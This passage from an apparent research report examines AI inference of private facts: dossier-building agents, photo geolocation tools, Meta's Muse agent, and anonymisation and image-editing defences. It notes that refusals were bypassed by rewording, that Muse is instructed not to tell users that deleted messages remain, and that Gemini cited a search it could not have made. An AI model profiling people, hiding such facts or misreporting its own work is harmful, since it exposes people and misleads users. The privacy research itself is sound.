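The investigators also had AI services, so a lack of modern tools doesn't explain the result. But the study had only seven subjects, and a few with unusually large or small online records could have changed the scores considerably. The rules also kept the investigators from doing much of their normal work, such as interviewing witnesses, visiting places and using some offline sources. Nobody measured how they would have done with ten hours instead of four. The price difference is large enough to hold despite most of these limitations, but the 23-point lead at $70 is less certain.

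At $70 per person, looking up every user of a website would be too expensive, but a jealous former partner or an employer checking five shortlisted candidates could afford it.

### What volunteers found in their own dossiers

In the second experiment, the agent wrote dossiers on about 140 volunteers, 89 of whom read theirs in full and answered a questionnaire. According to Antipov, the agent started with a name and enough detail to distinguish the person from others with the same name. The average dossier contained 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100.

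The participants rated the accuracy of their dossiers 8.2 out of 10 on average. About 80% found at least one fact that they thought would be extremely hard to discover, and the median participant counted 11 surprising findings. The median participant estimated that a person would need 30 hours to produce the same material, which would cost about $2,160 at the investigators' average rate. Another 12% doubted that a human specialist could do it at all. Of all participants, 27% thought that the information could do serious harm if it got out.

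The 30-hour estimate is the weakest of these figures. The participants know their own lives but probably not how investigators work, and people easily overestimate how well hidden their secrets are. The contest with the three investigators is better evidence of what the agent saves. The participants had also agreed to have an AI system investigate them, which very private people would be less likely to do, and about 50 of the 140 didn't complete the questionnaire.

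Some 97% of participants found at least one mistake in their dossier. The researchers checked 20 dossiers in detail and found that only about 3% of claims were false, with another 2% impossible to settle. Even a low error rate makes a mistake likely in a long dossier. If each claim had an independent 3% chance of being false, a dossier with about 115 claims would have a 97% chance of containing an error.

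One dossier attributed a Facebook page to a participant's sister, but the page belonged to the family cat. Another wrongly accused a participant of exaggerating their achievements, which the participant said could end someone's career. The Chinese technology site ifanr (2026) reports in *AI 已经能开盒所有人* that participants judged 13% of the errors they assessed to be capable of serious harm. If a dossier contains 300 claims, a guess that allows about 40 words for each, about nine would be false and one of those could do serious harm, but a reader who didn't know the person couldn't easily tell which one.

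Paleka and colleagues also tried to mislead the agent, with one volunteer's help. According to ifanr, they planted mild falsehoods online. They thanked an invented girlfriend in a paper's acknowledgements, changed a birth year and home town on social media, and adjusted the dates of an internship on LinkedIn. The agent compared these with other sources and wrote in the dossier that the person was deliberately obscuring their details. Only the invented girlfriend had any effect, raising the cost by 5%. The test involved one person and mild falsehoods, and years of truthful records were probably still online. Someone who had given false details from the start might do better.

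Afterward, 42% of participants said AI assistants should usually refuse to profile people, and 14% said they should usually help. The other 44% chose neither. ifanr reports that the researchers kept the details of the agent private because of the risk of misuse. That is a sensible precaution, but it prevents other teams from rerunning the experiment to check the results.

### Comparing the studies

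The studies measure success in different ways, and their percentages are easy to misread side by side.

| Study | Starting point | Result | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues, open web | Stripped Hacker News profile | 67% named correctly, 90% precision | $1–4 |
| Ko and colleagues, AOL searches | Search history | 10 people identified from 40 chosen histories | – |
| Chen and colleagues | Name and affiliation | Over 90% of reported facts accurate | Under $3 |
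| Paleka and colleagues, questions | Name and identifying details | 55% of questions right, or 78% with more money | $16, or $70 |
| Paleka and colleagues, dossiers | Name and identifying details | Rated 8.2 out of 10 for accuracy | About $100 |

Chen and colleagues' agent costs a fraction as much to run as Paleka and colleagues' agent, but its 90% can't be compared directly with the other agent's 78% because the two figures measure different things. The 90% is the share of facts in a profile that were true, a form of precision. An agent could achieve it by reporting only a person's job, university and publications. The 78% is the share of hard questions, written in advance, that the agent could answer, so it is closer to recall. The closest equivalent to the 90% in Paleka and colleagues' study is the roughly 95% of claims that held up in the 20 dossiers they checked.

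### Which facts the agents inferred and which they gathered

An agent gathers a fact when it finds a source that states it, as ChatGPT's deep research tool did with the name of a pet in a web page's code. It infers a fact when it works out something that no source states. Chen and colleagues make a similar distinction, dividing what agents find into three layers. The top layer is information that a search engine could find, such as a phone number on a web page. The middle layer is facts that a reader can work out from a single source, and their example is the hook-turn comment. The bottom layer is facts that a reader can work out only by combining several sources.

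They illustrate the bottom layer with an invented student who posts a screenshot of an email accepting a paper at a security conference, with the names covered, and says it is their first paper. Another post praises the food near campus, and the platform shows that it came from a city with only one university. The conference has published a list of accepted papers with their authors and affiliations, so a patient reader can find the student's name. Every step uses public information, but no page links the account to that name.

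The same is true of unmasking in general. The agent may gather all the supporting facts, but it has to infer the link between the account and the name unless the owner has stated it somewhere. The Hacker News, AOL and interview results are therefore evidence about inference, even though the agents also did a lot of ordinary searching.

The dossiers are more mixed, as the examples that Paleka and colleagues publish show. The agent inferred one volunteer's home address from a family email address whose domain name was made up of the street's initials and the house number. The volunteer thought that the address wasn't recorded anywhere online and that the agent "must have puzzled it out by itself". The agent also inferred that another volunteer had been unfaithful, dating one relationship to 2017–2019 and writing that another "may run back to 2017". The volunteer confirmed the overlap. The agent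 worked out people's time zones from when they had saved changes to their computer code.

The agent probably found other details in published sources rather than inferring them. One dossier reported that a volunteer's father had disappeared from the family home and gave the town and date. Most of the volunteer's friends didn't know, but the agent could hardly have deduced such details, so somebody had almost certainly published them. A fourth volunteer was surprised that the agent had connected her with her father, a colonel, because neither of them had ever written publicly about the connection. A relative or a newspaper may have done so, and it's unclear from the published example whether the agent read about the connection or inferred it.

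People's surprise is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent inferred something, because they tend to know what they have posted themselves but much less about what relatives, employers and local newspapers have posted about them. The 80% of participants who found something they thought was hard to discover were reacting both to facts the agent had looked up and to facts it had inferred, and the investigators' 88 questions also tested both. The study is strong evidence that investigating people has become cheap, but weaker evidence about how much of the gain comes from inference.

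A gathered fact has a source that readers can check and that the person in the dossier can ask to have taken down. The volunteer whose father disappeared could at least ask the website to remove the report, but the volunteer whose email domain gave away the house number has no false or intrusive page to complain about and would have to change the family's email address.

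## Who is harmed, and what happens when an inference is wrong?

Researchers have much better evidence that AI models can work out private facts than of who has been harmed as a result. One reason is that victims seldom find out that an inference was involved. A woman whose stalker appears at her door can't tell whether he worked out her address from a photograph, bought it or followed her home, and a rejected job applicant doesn't see what the employer inferred. Most of the evidence therefore comes from journalists, researchers and companies showing what a tool can do.

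### Stalkers, doxxers and fraudsters

One of the few documented attempts at misuse involves GeoSpy, the geolocation tool. Almost anyone could use it at first. Antipov writes that its maker, Graylark Technologies, restricted access after news reports that members of its user community had asked for help stalking women. Antipov doesn't say whether any of these users found the woman they were after. The company now sells only to vetted government, police and corporate customers.

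In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent that sends emails, books travel and shops for its users. Antipov describes what happened when journalists at Hunterbrook spent two days asking it to find members of particular groups. These included undocumented immigrants, transgender schoolteachers, Iranian dissidents, and women who had written about ordering abortion pills in states that ban them. Muse returned 10 to 100 accounts per request. It also named a person whose identity news outlets had withheld for fear of harassment, and linked several pseudonymous accounts to one owner. It sometimes refused, but the journalists easily got around the refusals.

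Many of these people had posted the sensitive fact themselves, so Muse gathered it and inferred only the link to a name or another account. That link can be enough to out someone, such as a teacher who has told an online support group that she is transgender but hasn't told her school. Muse also has an advantage over rival assistants, because Meta doesn't give outsiders a general way to search Facebook and Instagram posts. The journalists were testing the agent, and Antipov reports no victims.

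The evidence on tailored scams is weaker. In ABC7 Chicago's *AI scammers may use vacation photos to expose travelers' locations, experts warn* (2026), Steve Grobman of the security company McAfee describes how a fraudster who learns from a holiday photo which country a traveller is in could pose as an official and demand an unpaid exit tax, or imitate the traveller's voice and ask relatives for money. McAfee analysed 20,000 images and found some clue to the location in 91% of them. A clue is often not enough to find the exact place, and the best models locate only about a quarter of outdoor photographs to within a kilometre. But the exit-tax scam needs only the country, which models get right far more often. McAfee sells protection against scams, and Grobman mentions no actual victim.

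### Police and governments

Graylark renamed its GeoSpy tool Raven in April 2026. In October, Cox (2026) reported in *Cops Can Use AI to Pinpoint Your Home with Just One Photo* that Graylark now says Raven can identify a specific house from a single photograph taken inside.

Antipov says the user uploads a picture of a room and chooses a city, and Raven checks the picture against photographs of properties there. It compares lasting features such as the layout, floors, cupboards, plumbing and windows, so it doesn't need a copy of the same photograph. It returns a ranked list of addresses, each with a similarity score. In Graylark's demonstrations, a picture of a washing machine and dryer led to an Airbnb flat in Charlotte, North Carolina, and a picture of a bathroom led to a holiday let in Montecito, California.

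"Pinpoint" overstates what the tool does. A photograph has one true address, so at least nine homes in a list of ten candidates have nothing to do with the case. If a developer fitted every kitchen in a block alike, the picture may match dozens of flats equally well, and no model could choose between them. If nobody photographed the home for a listing, the collection may not include the right address. Graylark chose the demonstrations, which matched pictures on property and holiday-rental sites, where the tool should work best. Graylark warns that the similarity score is not the probability of a correct match and that a person must check the results.

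The Los Angeles Police Department and the Miami-Dade sheriff's office have bought access to GeoSpy, and Graylark trained a separate model for Miami-Dade. A spokesperson for the sheriff's office said it had used GeoSpy in only a few cases, mostly as an experiment, with no resulting arrests or significant breakthroughs. This is the most useful evidence available about how the tool performs in practice, and the results are much less impressive than the demonstrations.

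Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* (2026) lists covert surveillance and discriminatory policing among the immediate risks of AI geolocation. The Muse test is the closest thing to a demonstration of how AI could be used for immigration enforcement and the monitoring of critics, since an official could type the same requests as the journalists. Antipov reports no agency doing so. Such use would newly expose people who attended one protest or left one angry comment, because no agency would have assigned an investigator to them. Government personnel are exposed too, as the journalists also asked Muse for agents of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, and for serving sailors.

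### Companies

According to TIME's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026), Muse keeps files on each user and on the people who appear in the user's chats, messages and emails, and updates them every hour. The files cover how people met, what they have in common and what they quarrel about. Muse also infers goals that users "have not said out loud" and learns how to prompt each user. One example in its instructions is "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM."

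Meta did not dispute these findings. It says that Muse remembers what matters to users to help them, and that neither its advertising system nor other users' agents receive the data. Users can read and export the files, though it's unclear how many know that.

Muse agents do send Meta general lessons, such as when nudges work best, after removing names and other identifying details. This hides whom the lessons came from, but Meta can still use the lessons to influence everyone else, just as the smoking study could raise Mary's premiums whether or not she took part.

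In November, Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, opened a multistate investigation into Meta's Muse AI, according to 96.7 KISS FM's *Montana AG Knudsen Opens Multistate Probe Into Meta's Muse AI Over Privacy* (2026). His office demanded records on how Muse collects data and builds profiles of people who don't use it, and gave Meta 30 days to respond.

People often fear the use of inferences in pricing, insurance and hiring most. A company can act on an inference without being sure of it. If an insurer thinks that each of ten applicants has a 30% chance of a chronic illness, it can charge all ten enough to cover the expected cost, and the seven or so healthy ones pay for an illness they don't have. The applicants might never learn why they were charged more. TIME reports no such use of Muse's files, so for now this is a risk rather than a documented harm.

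### What a 90% accurate test gets wrong

Suppose an agency screens 10,000 people for a sensitive trait that 2% of them have. Its model is right for 90% of the people with the trait and 90% of the people without it.

- Of the 200 people with the trait, the model flags 180 and misses 20.
- Of the 9,800 people without it, the model clears 8,820 and wrongly flags 980.

The precision is therefore

180 / (180 + 980) = 15.5%

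More than five in six of the people flagged don't have the trait. A vendor could still truthfully advertise the model as 90% accurate, although a program that never flagged anyone would be 98% accurate. The result depends heavily on how common the trait is among the people screened:

| Share with the trait | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 180 | 980 | 15.5% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 800 | 69.2% |
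| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 90.0% |

To reach 90% precision when 2% of 10,000 people have the trait, the model could wrongly flag only 20 of the 9,800 people without it. Its error rate on them would have to fall from 10% to 0.2%.

A second check helps if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. Applying an independent test with the same accuracy to the 1,160 people already flagged would leave 162 true flags and 98 false ones, a precision of 62%. A second language model reading the same posts would probably misread many of the same jokes and quotations, so the gain would be smaller.

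Monteiro and colleagues recorded how such mistakes arise in ordinary chats. When one participant pasted in a job advertisement, the system treated a detail from it as a fact about the participant. In another case it attached the wrong name to someone because of unrelated text, and in a third it inferred a lasting habit from a single request. Participants rated about 16% of the 215 inferences as inaccurate.

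People who are wrongly flagged often can't clear themselves without revealing something else about themselves. If a model wrongly labels a man gay in a country that punishes homosexuality, he has no document to prove otherwise, and denying it may draw more attention. A more accurate model would spare him, but it would also expose more men who are gay.

### Why a good report makes its mistakes more believable

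The more accurate a dossier is, the less likely a few checks are to catch its remaining errors. About 3% of the claims were false in the dossiers that Paleka and colleagues checked. At that rate, a reader who tests ten claims at random has a 74% chance of finding no mistake (0.97 to the tenth power). If 40% were false, the chance would be 0.6%, and the reader would soon discard the dossier.

Readers check the facts that are easy to look up, such as an employer, a degree or a home town, and these are usually right because a web page states them. An inferred affair or illness has no such page to check against and is probably more likely to be wrong. Successful checks of the easy facts can therefore lead readers to trust claims that nobody has checked.

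A language model can also state a guess as confidently as a fact, and may add a reason that sounds like evidence, as Gemini did when it cited a map search it could not have made. A hurried detective could likewise read a Raven similarity score of 95 as 95% certainty, despite Graylark's warning.

Errors can also spread when someone repeats a false claim about a person on a public page, because the next agent to investigate that person can find the claim and cite the page as a source.

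### Harm without disclosure

Some people are harmed even if nobody ever draws an inference about them. Privacy International warns that AI geolocation may have chilling effects on free expression and assembly, meaning that people avoid lawful speech or protest because they fear the consequences. A mild example is the advice in ABC7 Chicago's report to wait until after a holiday to post pictures from it.

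People are also bad at predicting what a model could infer from a text, so they can't easily remove just the risky parts. A cautious person may stop discussing an illness or a debt altogether, and a support forum then loses answers that would have helped others. This harm is hard to measure because nobody can count the posts that people decided not to write.

Some people are exposed through their relatives and friends. Muse's files cover contacts who never signed up, but Meta promises control to the user, who can tell Muse to forget something. TIME found that the original message may remain in the chat afterward, and that Meta instructs Muse not to point this out. Contacts can't even make the request, because the account belongs to someone else. A clue from one person can also expose a whole household, as a family email address did in Paleka and colleagues' study.

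### What the same skills are good for

Geolocation and linking scattered clues also help people. Investigators use them to check where someone filmed a suspected war crime, and a family could use a missing relative's last posted pictures to narrow a search. Since 2017, Europol, the EU's police agency, has published objects from the backgrounds of child abuse images and asked the public to recognise them, in the hope of finding where the abuse took place. Graylark promotes Raven for trafficking and exploitation investigations, where a picture of an unknown room may be the only lead.

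The base-rate problem is much smaller in these cases. Police who have a photograph of a crime know there is a real location to find, and they can check ten candidate addresses against other evidence. An agency that screens 10,000 people starts with no reason to suspect most of them and may lack the staff to check 1,160 flags.

A stalker, however, is also looking for one person and can check the candidate locations, perhaps by driving past them. The tool works equally well for both, so restricting who can use it matters more than improving its accuracy. Graylark vets its customers, which addresses stalkers but doesn't protect against misuse by the police. The evidence of benefit needs the same scrutiny as the evidence of harm. People did most of the well-known open-source investigations without these models, and Miami-Dade's experience doesn't yet show that Raven solves cases.

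### Which inferences users accept

For a study of ChatGPT users published in May 2026, Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that reads a person's exported chats, infers things about them and shows the messages behind each inference. Each participant chose one standout inference from each of six categories, and the tool added the most sensitive remaining one from each.

Average comfort with the inferences was about 4 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one. Comfort with inferences that participants found intrusive averaged 3.17 when the inferences were unsurprising and 1.74 when they were surprising. One participant accepted that an inference about how she planned things was right, but couldn't see how it would be useful to the system. Participants rated 166 inferences accurate, but didn't consider 23 of those useful for the system to have.

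Comfort also depended on who would use the inference and on its subject. These are average ratings out of 5:

| Inferences | AI provider, to improve chats | Advertisers | Outside tools that act for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.75 | 2.58 | 2.34 |
| About interests | 4.17 | 2.89 | 2.61 |
| About relationships | 3.11 | 2.09 | 2.03 |

Several participants reasoned that they had chosen to deal with the provider but not with anyone else. Some feared that advertisers would exploit a health problem or another weakness. The questions paired each recipient with only one purpose, so we can't tell from the ratings whether people objected to the recipient or the purpose.

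Participants wanted to correct wrong inferences, stop some accurate ones from being shared, and have others expire when a task ended. They also wanted outsiders to ask permission. Monteiro and colleagues recommend showing users the evidence for each new inference and letting them accept or reject it before the system relies on it. They acknowledge that constant approval requests could become a burden, but a single opt-out switch wouldn't let users treat inferences differently.

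The participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study were Americans, mostly young and very familiar with AI, and 15 of the 18 used language models every day. People who avoid chatbots because of privacy worries could not have taken part, since the study required a chat history. The researchers' tool made the inferences, and OpenAI may draw different ones. Participants rated only inferences about themselves, so the study did not measure what the friends and relatives mentioned in their chats would accept.

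## Which technical protections reduce inference, and at what cost?

Rewriting a post or editing a photograph before publishing it can halve what current models infer from it, and sometimes reduces it much further. The edited version loses some of its meaning, accuracy, or both. Platforms and AI providers can add protection after publication, but it is less effective against someone targeting a particular person.

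### Taking out names and places

The usual privacy tool blanks out names, addresses and dates in a text but misses other kinds of clues. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who mentions walking over to see the "left shark" live after their final exams. The left shark was a dancer in the 2015 Super Bowl halftime show in Glendale, Arizona, so a reader can tell where the writer was. Removing only some of the clues can also fail to protect the writer. If a comment reads "I was 9 when the first iPhone was released" and then gives the writer's age as 25, a reader can still work out the age after a tool hides the 25, because the iPhone came out in 2007.

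Staab and colleagues ran Microsoft's commercial redaction tool on 426 of the Reddit profiles from their 2023 study, where the tool had already done poorly. GPT-4's accuracy at inferring the writers' traits fell from 86.7% to 66.3%. In a separate test on synthetic comments, people rated the readability of the redacted versions 0.38 out of 1.

People who try to remove revealing details from their writing by hand have to know what gives them away, and mostly they don't. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, random guessing would have identified the right trait 40% of the time. Participants identified it 67% of the time when it was location and 21% when it was occupation. Only 8% got all four of their texts right, and 14% got none.

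The researchers then told each participant which trait the text revealed and asked for a rewrite that hid it. Only 28% of the rewrites worked. ChatGPT, given the same information and a simple prompt, succeeded with 50%. Rescriber, a tool that strips personal details from chatbot prompts, found something to remove in 78% of the texts. Its edits worked in 24% of those texts when it used placeholders and in 12% when it used vaguer words. For example, it changed "my wife" to "a family member", but the model still guessed that the writer was married.

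Most people paraphrased, which is the weakest approach because it tends to keep the clue. One participant hid a master's degree in business by changing "MBA" to "my degree". Another deleted "career-wise" but kept "MBA", which still revealed the degree. In a sample of 124 rewrites, paraphrasing worked 37% of the time, deleting the clue 63%, replacing it with a more general term 67%, and making it ambiguous 71%. The researchers deliberately picked similar numbers of successes and failures, so these rates are useful only for comparing the approaches. The 71% is based on only 14 rewrites, ten of which worked.

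### An attacker and an editor in a loop

Staab and colleagues' own method gives both jobs to language models. One model acts as the attacker. It reads the text, guesses the writer's traits and explains each guess. A second model, the editor, receives the text and the explanations and rewrites the passages that led to the guesses. The attacker then reads the new version, without seeing the old one, and tries again. In symbols,

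A_i = M_inf(t_i) and t_(i+1) = M_anon(t_i, A_i)

where t_i is the text after i rounds, M_inf is the attacker, A_i is its set of guesses and M_anon is the editor. The loop ends when the attacker can no longer infer the traits that the user wants to hide, or after a fixed number of rounds. In one example, the first round removed direct references to the writer's sex, the second removed subtler wording that still suggested it, and the attacker then gave up.

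With GPT-4 as both attacker and editor, inference accuracy on the Reddit profiles fell to 45.3% after three rounds and 41.6% after five. The attacker's explanations helped considerably. An editor without them did worse after five rounds than one with them did after two. GPT-4 was also the final judge, so the same model guided the edits and scored the result, but Staab and colleagues report that the results held up with other judges.

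The loop hides precise facts better than general ones. After three rounds, GPT-4 could name the right city for only 1.3% of the location labels that specified one, compared with 24.6% after ordinary redaction, but it still got the country right 46.1% of the time. Some of the remaining correct guesses are not really leakage. If every reference to the writer's sex is removed from a comment about which shade of lipstick to wear, a model will still guess that a woman wrote it and usually be right.

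The text also loses some meaning with each round of rewriting. Fifty people compared rewritten texts with the originals and scored how much of the meaning had survived. The average was 0.79 out of 1 after one round, 0.73 after two and 0.67 after three. Redacted texts scored 0.47. Each round cost less than 3.5 cents per comment. Llama 3.1 70B, which anyone can download, did almost as well as GPT-4, so users can protect their text without sending the original to an AI company.

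### Keeping what the message needs

The loop tries to hide every trait, but people often mention a trait on purpose. Someone asking for advice on living with diabetes has to mention the diabetes but not their town. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) built IntentAnony around this difference in *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*. A model first works out what the message is for, then lists the clues that point to each trait and limits how much the text may reveal about it. It removes clues that the purpose doesn't need and keeps or generalises the others.

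Shen and colleagues ran the older methods and their own on the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2. Their utility score combines meaning, readability, absence of invented content and overlap with the original wording.

| Method | Real Reddit profiles: traits inferred | Utility | SynthPAI: traits inferred | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 65.0% | 1.00 | 60.7% | 1.00 |
| Commercial redaction | 41.1% | 0.83 | 49.9% | 0.81 |
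| Attacker–editor loop | 36.5% | 0.79 | 33.4% | 0.72 |
| IntentAnony | 35.3% | 0.92 | 41.0% | 0.92 |

IntentAnony clearly damages the text less than the loop does. It protects about as well on real profiles but worse on SynthPAI, the set of comments by invented people. The utility score also favors methods that leave most words unchanged. Redaction scores higher than the loop, although its readability on the Reddit profiles was 0.37 and the loop's was 1.00. Protection was also weak for some traits. After IntentAnony, the model still inferred the sex of 73% of the real writers, down from 89%.

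Yan and colleagues kept the loop but gave the editor better directions, including a list of the words that most influence a model's guess. On SynthPAI, this cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 70.6% to 33.9%, compared with 41.9% under the original loop. On a second synthetic dataset, the original loop performed very slightly better.

Yan and colleagues also tried a defence that leaves the post as it is and adds a short string of characters to the end. A computer searches for a string that makes a model start its reply with a refusal when someone asks it to profile the writer. On four models that anyone can download, this cut profiling accuracy from between 41% and 57% to below 7%. But the search needs the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, so they could not use it on GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attacker who notices the string can also delete it.

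### Disguising a photograph

There are two main ways to protect a photograph. Adversarial perturbation makes many tiny changes to the image, chosen so that a model misreads it while a person sees nothing odd. Clue editing replaces or removes the few details that reveal where it was taken.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, used perturbation, adjusting each picture so that GeoCLIP, the matching program in Bellingcat's test, would associate it with a false location. The effect carried over to commercial models when they estimated exact locations. On high-risk everyday photographs, GPT-5's median error rose from 6 km to 54 km and Claude Opus 4.5's from 5 km to 41 km, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose only from 18 km to 26 km. The paper's headline claim of errors above 2,500 km matches only one model's results, on street-view pictures.

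The perturbation survived resizing and JPEG compression, which photo-sharing sites routinely apply. Purification, in which an attacker uses an image generator to clean the picture, undid much of the protection. On a subset of vulnerable pictures, GPT-5's average location error was 20 km for the originals, 194 km with the protection and 50 km after purification.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *GeoCloak* that editing the clues in a picture hides its location better than perturbation does. These clues are often small, such as a floor sign in Khmer script that gives away Cambodia. In their system, one model finds clues and tries to name the place, and another edits the picture until the first gets it wrong. In one Moroccan scene, two attempts to change a shop sign damaged the picture too much, so the system undid them and replaced a sofa, and the first model then guessed Algeria. On one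 dataset, attackers named the right city for 24.1% of the original pictures, 15.4% when the system could use only perturbation, 5.1% when it could use only editing, and 4.0% when it could use both.

Shi and colleagues built GeoShift, a defence that edits a picture to suggest a chosen false location with a similar climate and landscape. In a picture of a tall ship in San Diego, it gave the ship a new name and an Australian flag, changed a sign and added a faint watermark reading "Sydney". Coherent edits like these protected location better than simply removing the revealing details. GPT-5 mini, used as the attacker, placed 10.9% of pictures within a kilometre of their true location after removal and 2.5% after GeoShift.

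VeilLens (Jin, Li and Sun, 2026) lets users decide how much to reveal, for example the region but not the city. It shows each clue with an explanation, and the user accepts or rejects each edit. The following results come from different sets of photographs, so they show the size of each effect but can't be used to rank the methods.

| Protection | Attacking model | Placed exactly, original | Placed exactly, protected | Still placed in the wider area |
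|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation, Wang and colleagues | GPT-5 | 19.1% within 1 km | 2.3% | 73.8% within 200 km |
| GeoCloak, Wu and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.3% in the right city | 13.8% | – |
| GeoShift, Shi and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | 25.7% within 1 km | 3.8% | 21.5% within 200 km |
| VeilLens, Jin and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.2% within 0.5 km | 14.6% | 52.8% within 100 km |

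Even when Jin and colleagues set VeilLens to hide the city, Gemini 3.1 Pro located 36.4% of the pictures to within 10 km. VeilLens also did little better than asking an image generator, GPT-Image-2, to hide the location in one step. With that one-step edit, 17.4% of the pictures were still located to within half a kilometre and 50.4% to within 100 km.

Compression hardly affects the edits, since it doesn't restore the original signs. Attackers who suspect editing do better. When Wu and colleagues told five models to ignore clues that looked manipulated, the models named the right city for 15.9% of GeoCloak's pictures, up from 11.1%. Allowing Gemini 3 Flash three guesses per picture raised the share of GeoShift's pictures it located to within a kilometre from 3.8% to 9.0%. In 65% of GeoShift's failures, the attacking model had detected that the clues contradicted each other, as the dossier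 agent did with one volunteer's planted falsehoods. Someone who posts several pictures of the same street is harder to protect, because edits pointing to different false places would reveal the editing.

GeoShift costs about 6 cents and takes about 36 seconds per picture. GeoCloak costs a median of 32 cents and takes a median of 8 minutes. GeoCloak also needs the picture's true location, which goes to an outside company unless the user runs the models locally. When GeoCloak used open models, attackers' accuracy was 7.4% instead of 4.0%.

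The larger drawback is that the edited picture is no longer accurate. A false flag makes a holiday photo a small forgery, and the same edits to a picture of a bombed street would mislead investigators who depend on such details. Even so, in a study of 25 people, participants preferred VeilLens's version to the original in 71% of answers, and 13 said they would use the tool now. Wu and colleagues reasonably leave landmark pictures out of their tests because people who photograph the Eiffel Tower usually want others to know they are in Paris.

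### What platforms can limit

Platforms can make it harder for agents to collect the material they search. If Hacker News let each visitor open only 100 profiles a day, someone comparing all 89,000 active accounts would need almost two and a half years or a great many false accounts. Someone reading one former partner's posts would not notice the limit. Limits on bulk access therefore hinder mass searches more than targeted ones, and they also get in the way of researchers and archivists.

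Shorter retention and private histories help the single target more because both reduce the evidence. Reddit film fans who had posted less, for example, were much harder to match. But deletion has to cover far more than the obviously revealing posts, since a profiling system still made most of its guesses after the posts it had cited were removed. This evidence is indirect, because neither experiment tested a platform's actual settings.

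Hiding a post history today doesn't remove old posts from existing copies, and the Reddit comments that Staab and colleagues used were already in several large public data dumps. It also doesn't hide anything from the platform's own AI. Meta's Muse already searches posts that outsiders can't.

Many platforms strip the stored coordinates from photographs, but a street sign in the picture can still reveal the location. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that platforms could apply their perturbation to uploads, which takes about two minutes per picture on a powerful graphics card. Jin and colleagues put uploads to the large platforms at billions of images a day. Protecting one billion a day would require about 1.4 million such cards running around the clock. Unless the method becomes far faster, platforms could realistically offer it only for selected pictures.

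### What AI providers can refuse

A provider can forbid profiling in its usage policy, but the policy works only if the provider notices violations. Violations are hard to notice when profiling is split into ordinary tasks. Recruiters and market researchers ask for summaries of someone's comments, comparisons of two descriptions and ranked shortlists every day.

Refusals act sooner but are easy to get around. In Wang, Li and colleagues' main tests, GPT-5 gave a usable answer for 91% of the high-risk photographs and Claude Opus 4.5 for 83%. They report that rewording the prompts raised the response rate to location questions to 100%. Wording also mattered in tests by Wu and colleagues. OpenAI's o3 named the right city for 46.9% of pictures when asked plainly but 38.1% with a more elaborate method, largely because the model refused more often with the elaborate method. Someone who is refused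 repeatedly can also switch to a downloadable model, which no provider monitors.

Refusing more often would block some stalkers, but also many other people. A journalist checking where someone filmed an air strike and a man hunting for his former partner can send the same kind of picture with the same question. The provider sees the words, the picture and the account's history, but can't verify the user's stated purpose. A filter that reacts to the topic rather than the profiling, as Google's may have done in the 2023 Reddit test, could also turn away a victim of domestic violence asking for help.

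A provider could instead have its model give less detailed answers. *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) sorts answers into three levels: an exact place, a country or city, and nothing more specific than a region larger than a country. Human annotators chose the level that suited each picture. An exact answer can be appropriate for a picture of a famous landmark but not for one of a private home.

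The researchers first found that a model's internal state, just before it answers, predicts the suitable level better than the answer itself reflects it. Their method reads that state, assigns the picture to one of the three levels, and then adjusts the model's internal numbers while it writes, to make the answer vaguer or more exact. For pictures at the middle level it changes nothing. These are the results for Llama 3.2 11B:

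| Method | Answer too exact | Answer too vague |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 40.7% | 20.6% |
| Fixed privacy instruction | 23.9% | 40.7% |
| Further training on suitable answers | 12.3% | 27.2% |
| Adjusting the internal state | 28.0% | 17.7% |

The fixed instruction, which needs the fewest resources, mostly reduced one mistake while increasing the other. It changed almost nothing on another model, Qwen3.5 4B. Adjusting the internal state was the only method that reduced both mistakes on Llama, but the answer was still at the wrong level nearly half the time. Chen and colleagues tested only small models. Their method also requires control of the model's internals, so a provider could use it, but a stalker running a downloaded copy could leave it out.

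It also treats a stalker and a journalist alike, because the level of detail depends on the picture and not on who is asking. A picture of a residential street gets a vague answer whether the user is looking for a victim or for evidence of a crime. The alternative is to vet the people who need exact answers, as Graylark does for its police tool, but that would leave out many freelance investigators and small newsrooms.

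Providers could at least publish, in the system card (the safety report that often accompanies a new model), how often the model fulfils stalking-type requests and how often it refuses legitimate ones. Anthropic's location tests show that a provider can measure inference about people in detail, but users can't learn from the accuracy figures whether Claude would help a stranger find them.

### Protecting against models that don't exist yet

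A protection that works when someone posts may fail later, because an attacker can save the post and wait for a better model. Staab and colleagues acknowledge that text protected against GPT-4 may not be protected against a stronger attacker or one with more background knowledge. GeoCloak, which Wu and colleagues built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, was somewhat less effective against a newer model. Gemini 2.5 Pro could still name the right city for 9.5% of protected pictures, and Gemini 3.1 Pro could do so for 13.8%.

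Better models also improve the defence. In Staab and colleagues' tests, each larger model in the same family anonymised text better than the smaller ones. But anonymising only helps with material that nobody has published yet. Replacing an old post with a safer version may even help an attacker who saved the original, because comparing the two shows which words the writer considered revealing.

Some protections should last longer than others. Perturbation exploits how particular models process images, and Shi and colleagues warn that it may go out of date quickly as models change. The refusal strings also depend on particular models. Deleting a clue lowers the limit on what any model, however capable, can infer. If a commuter writes "I hate that intersection" and leaves out the hook turn, every later model has less evidence to use, unless the commuter's other posts mention trams.

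## Does inferring a fact from public information violate privacy?

Philosophers disagree about whether it wrongs people to infer private facts about them from material they chose to publish, such as traffic complaints, holiday albums and LinkedIn pages.

### The sceptic's case

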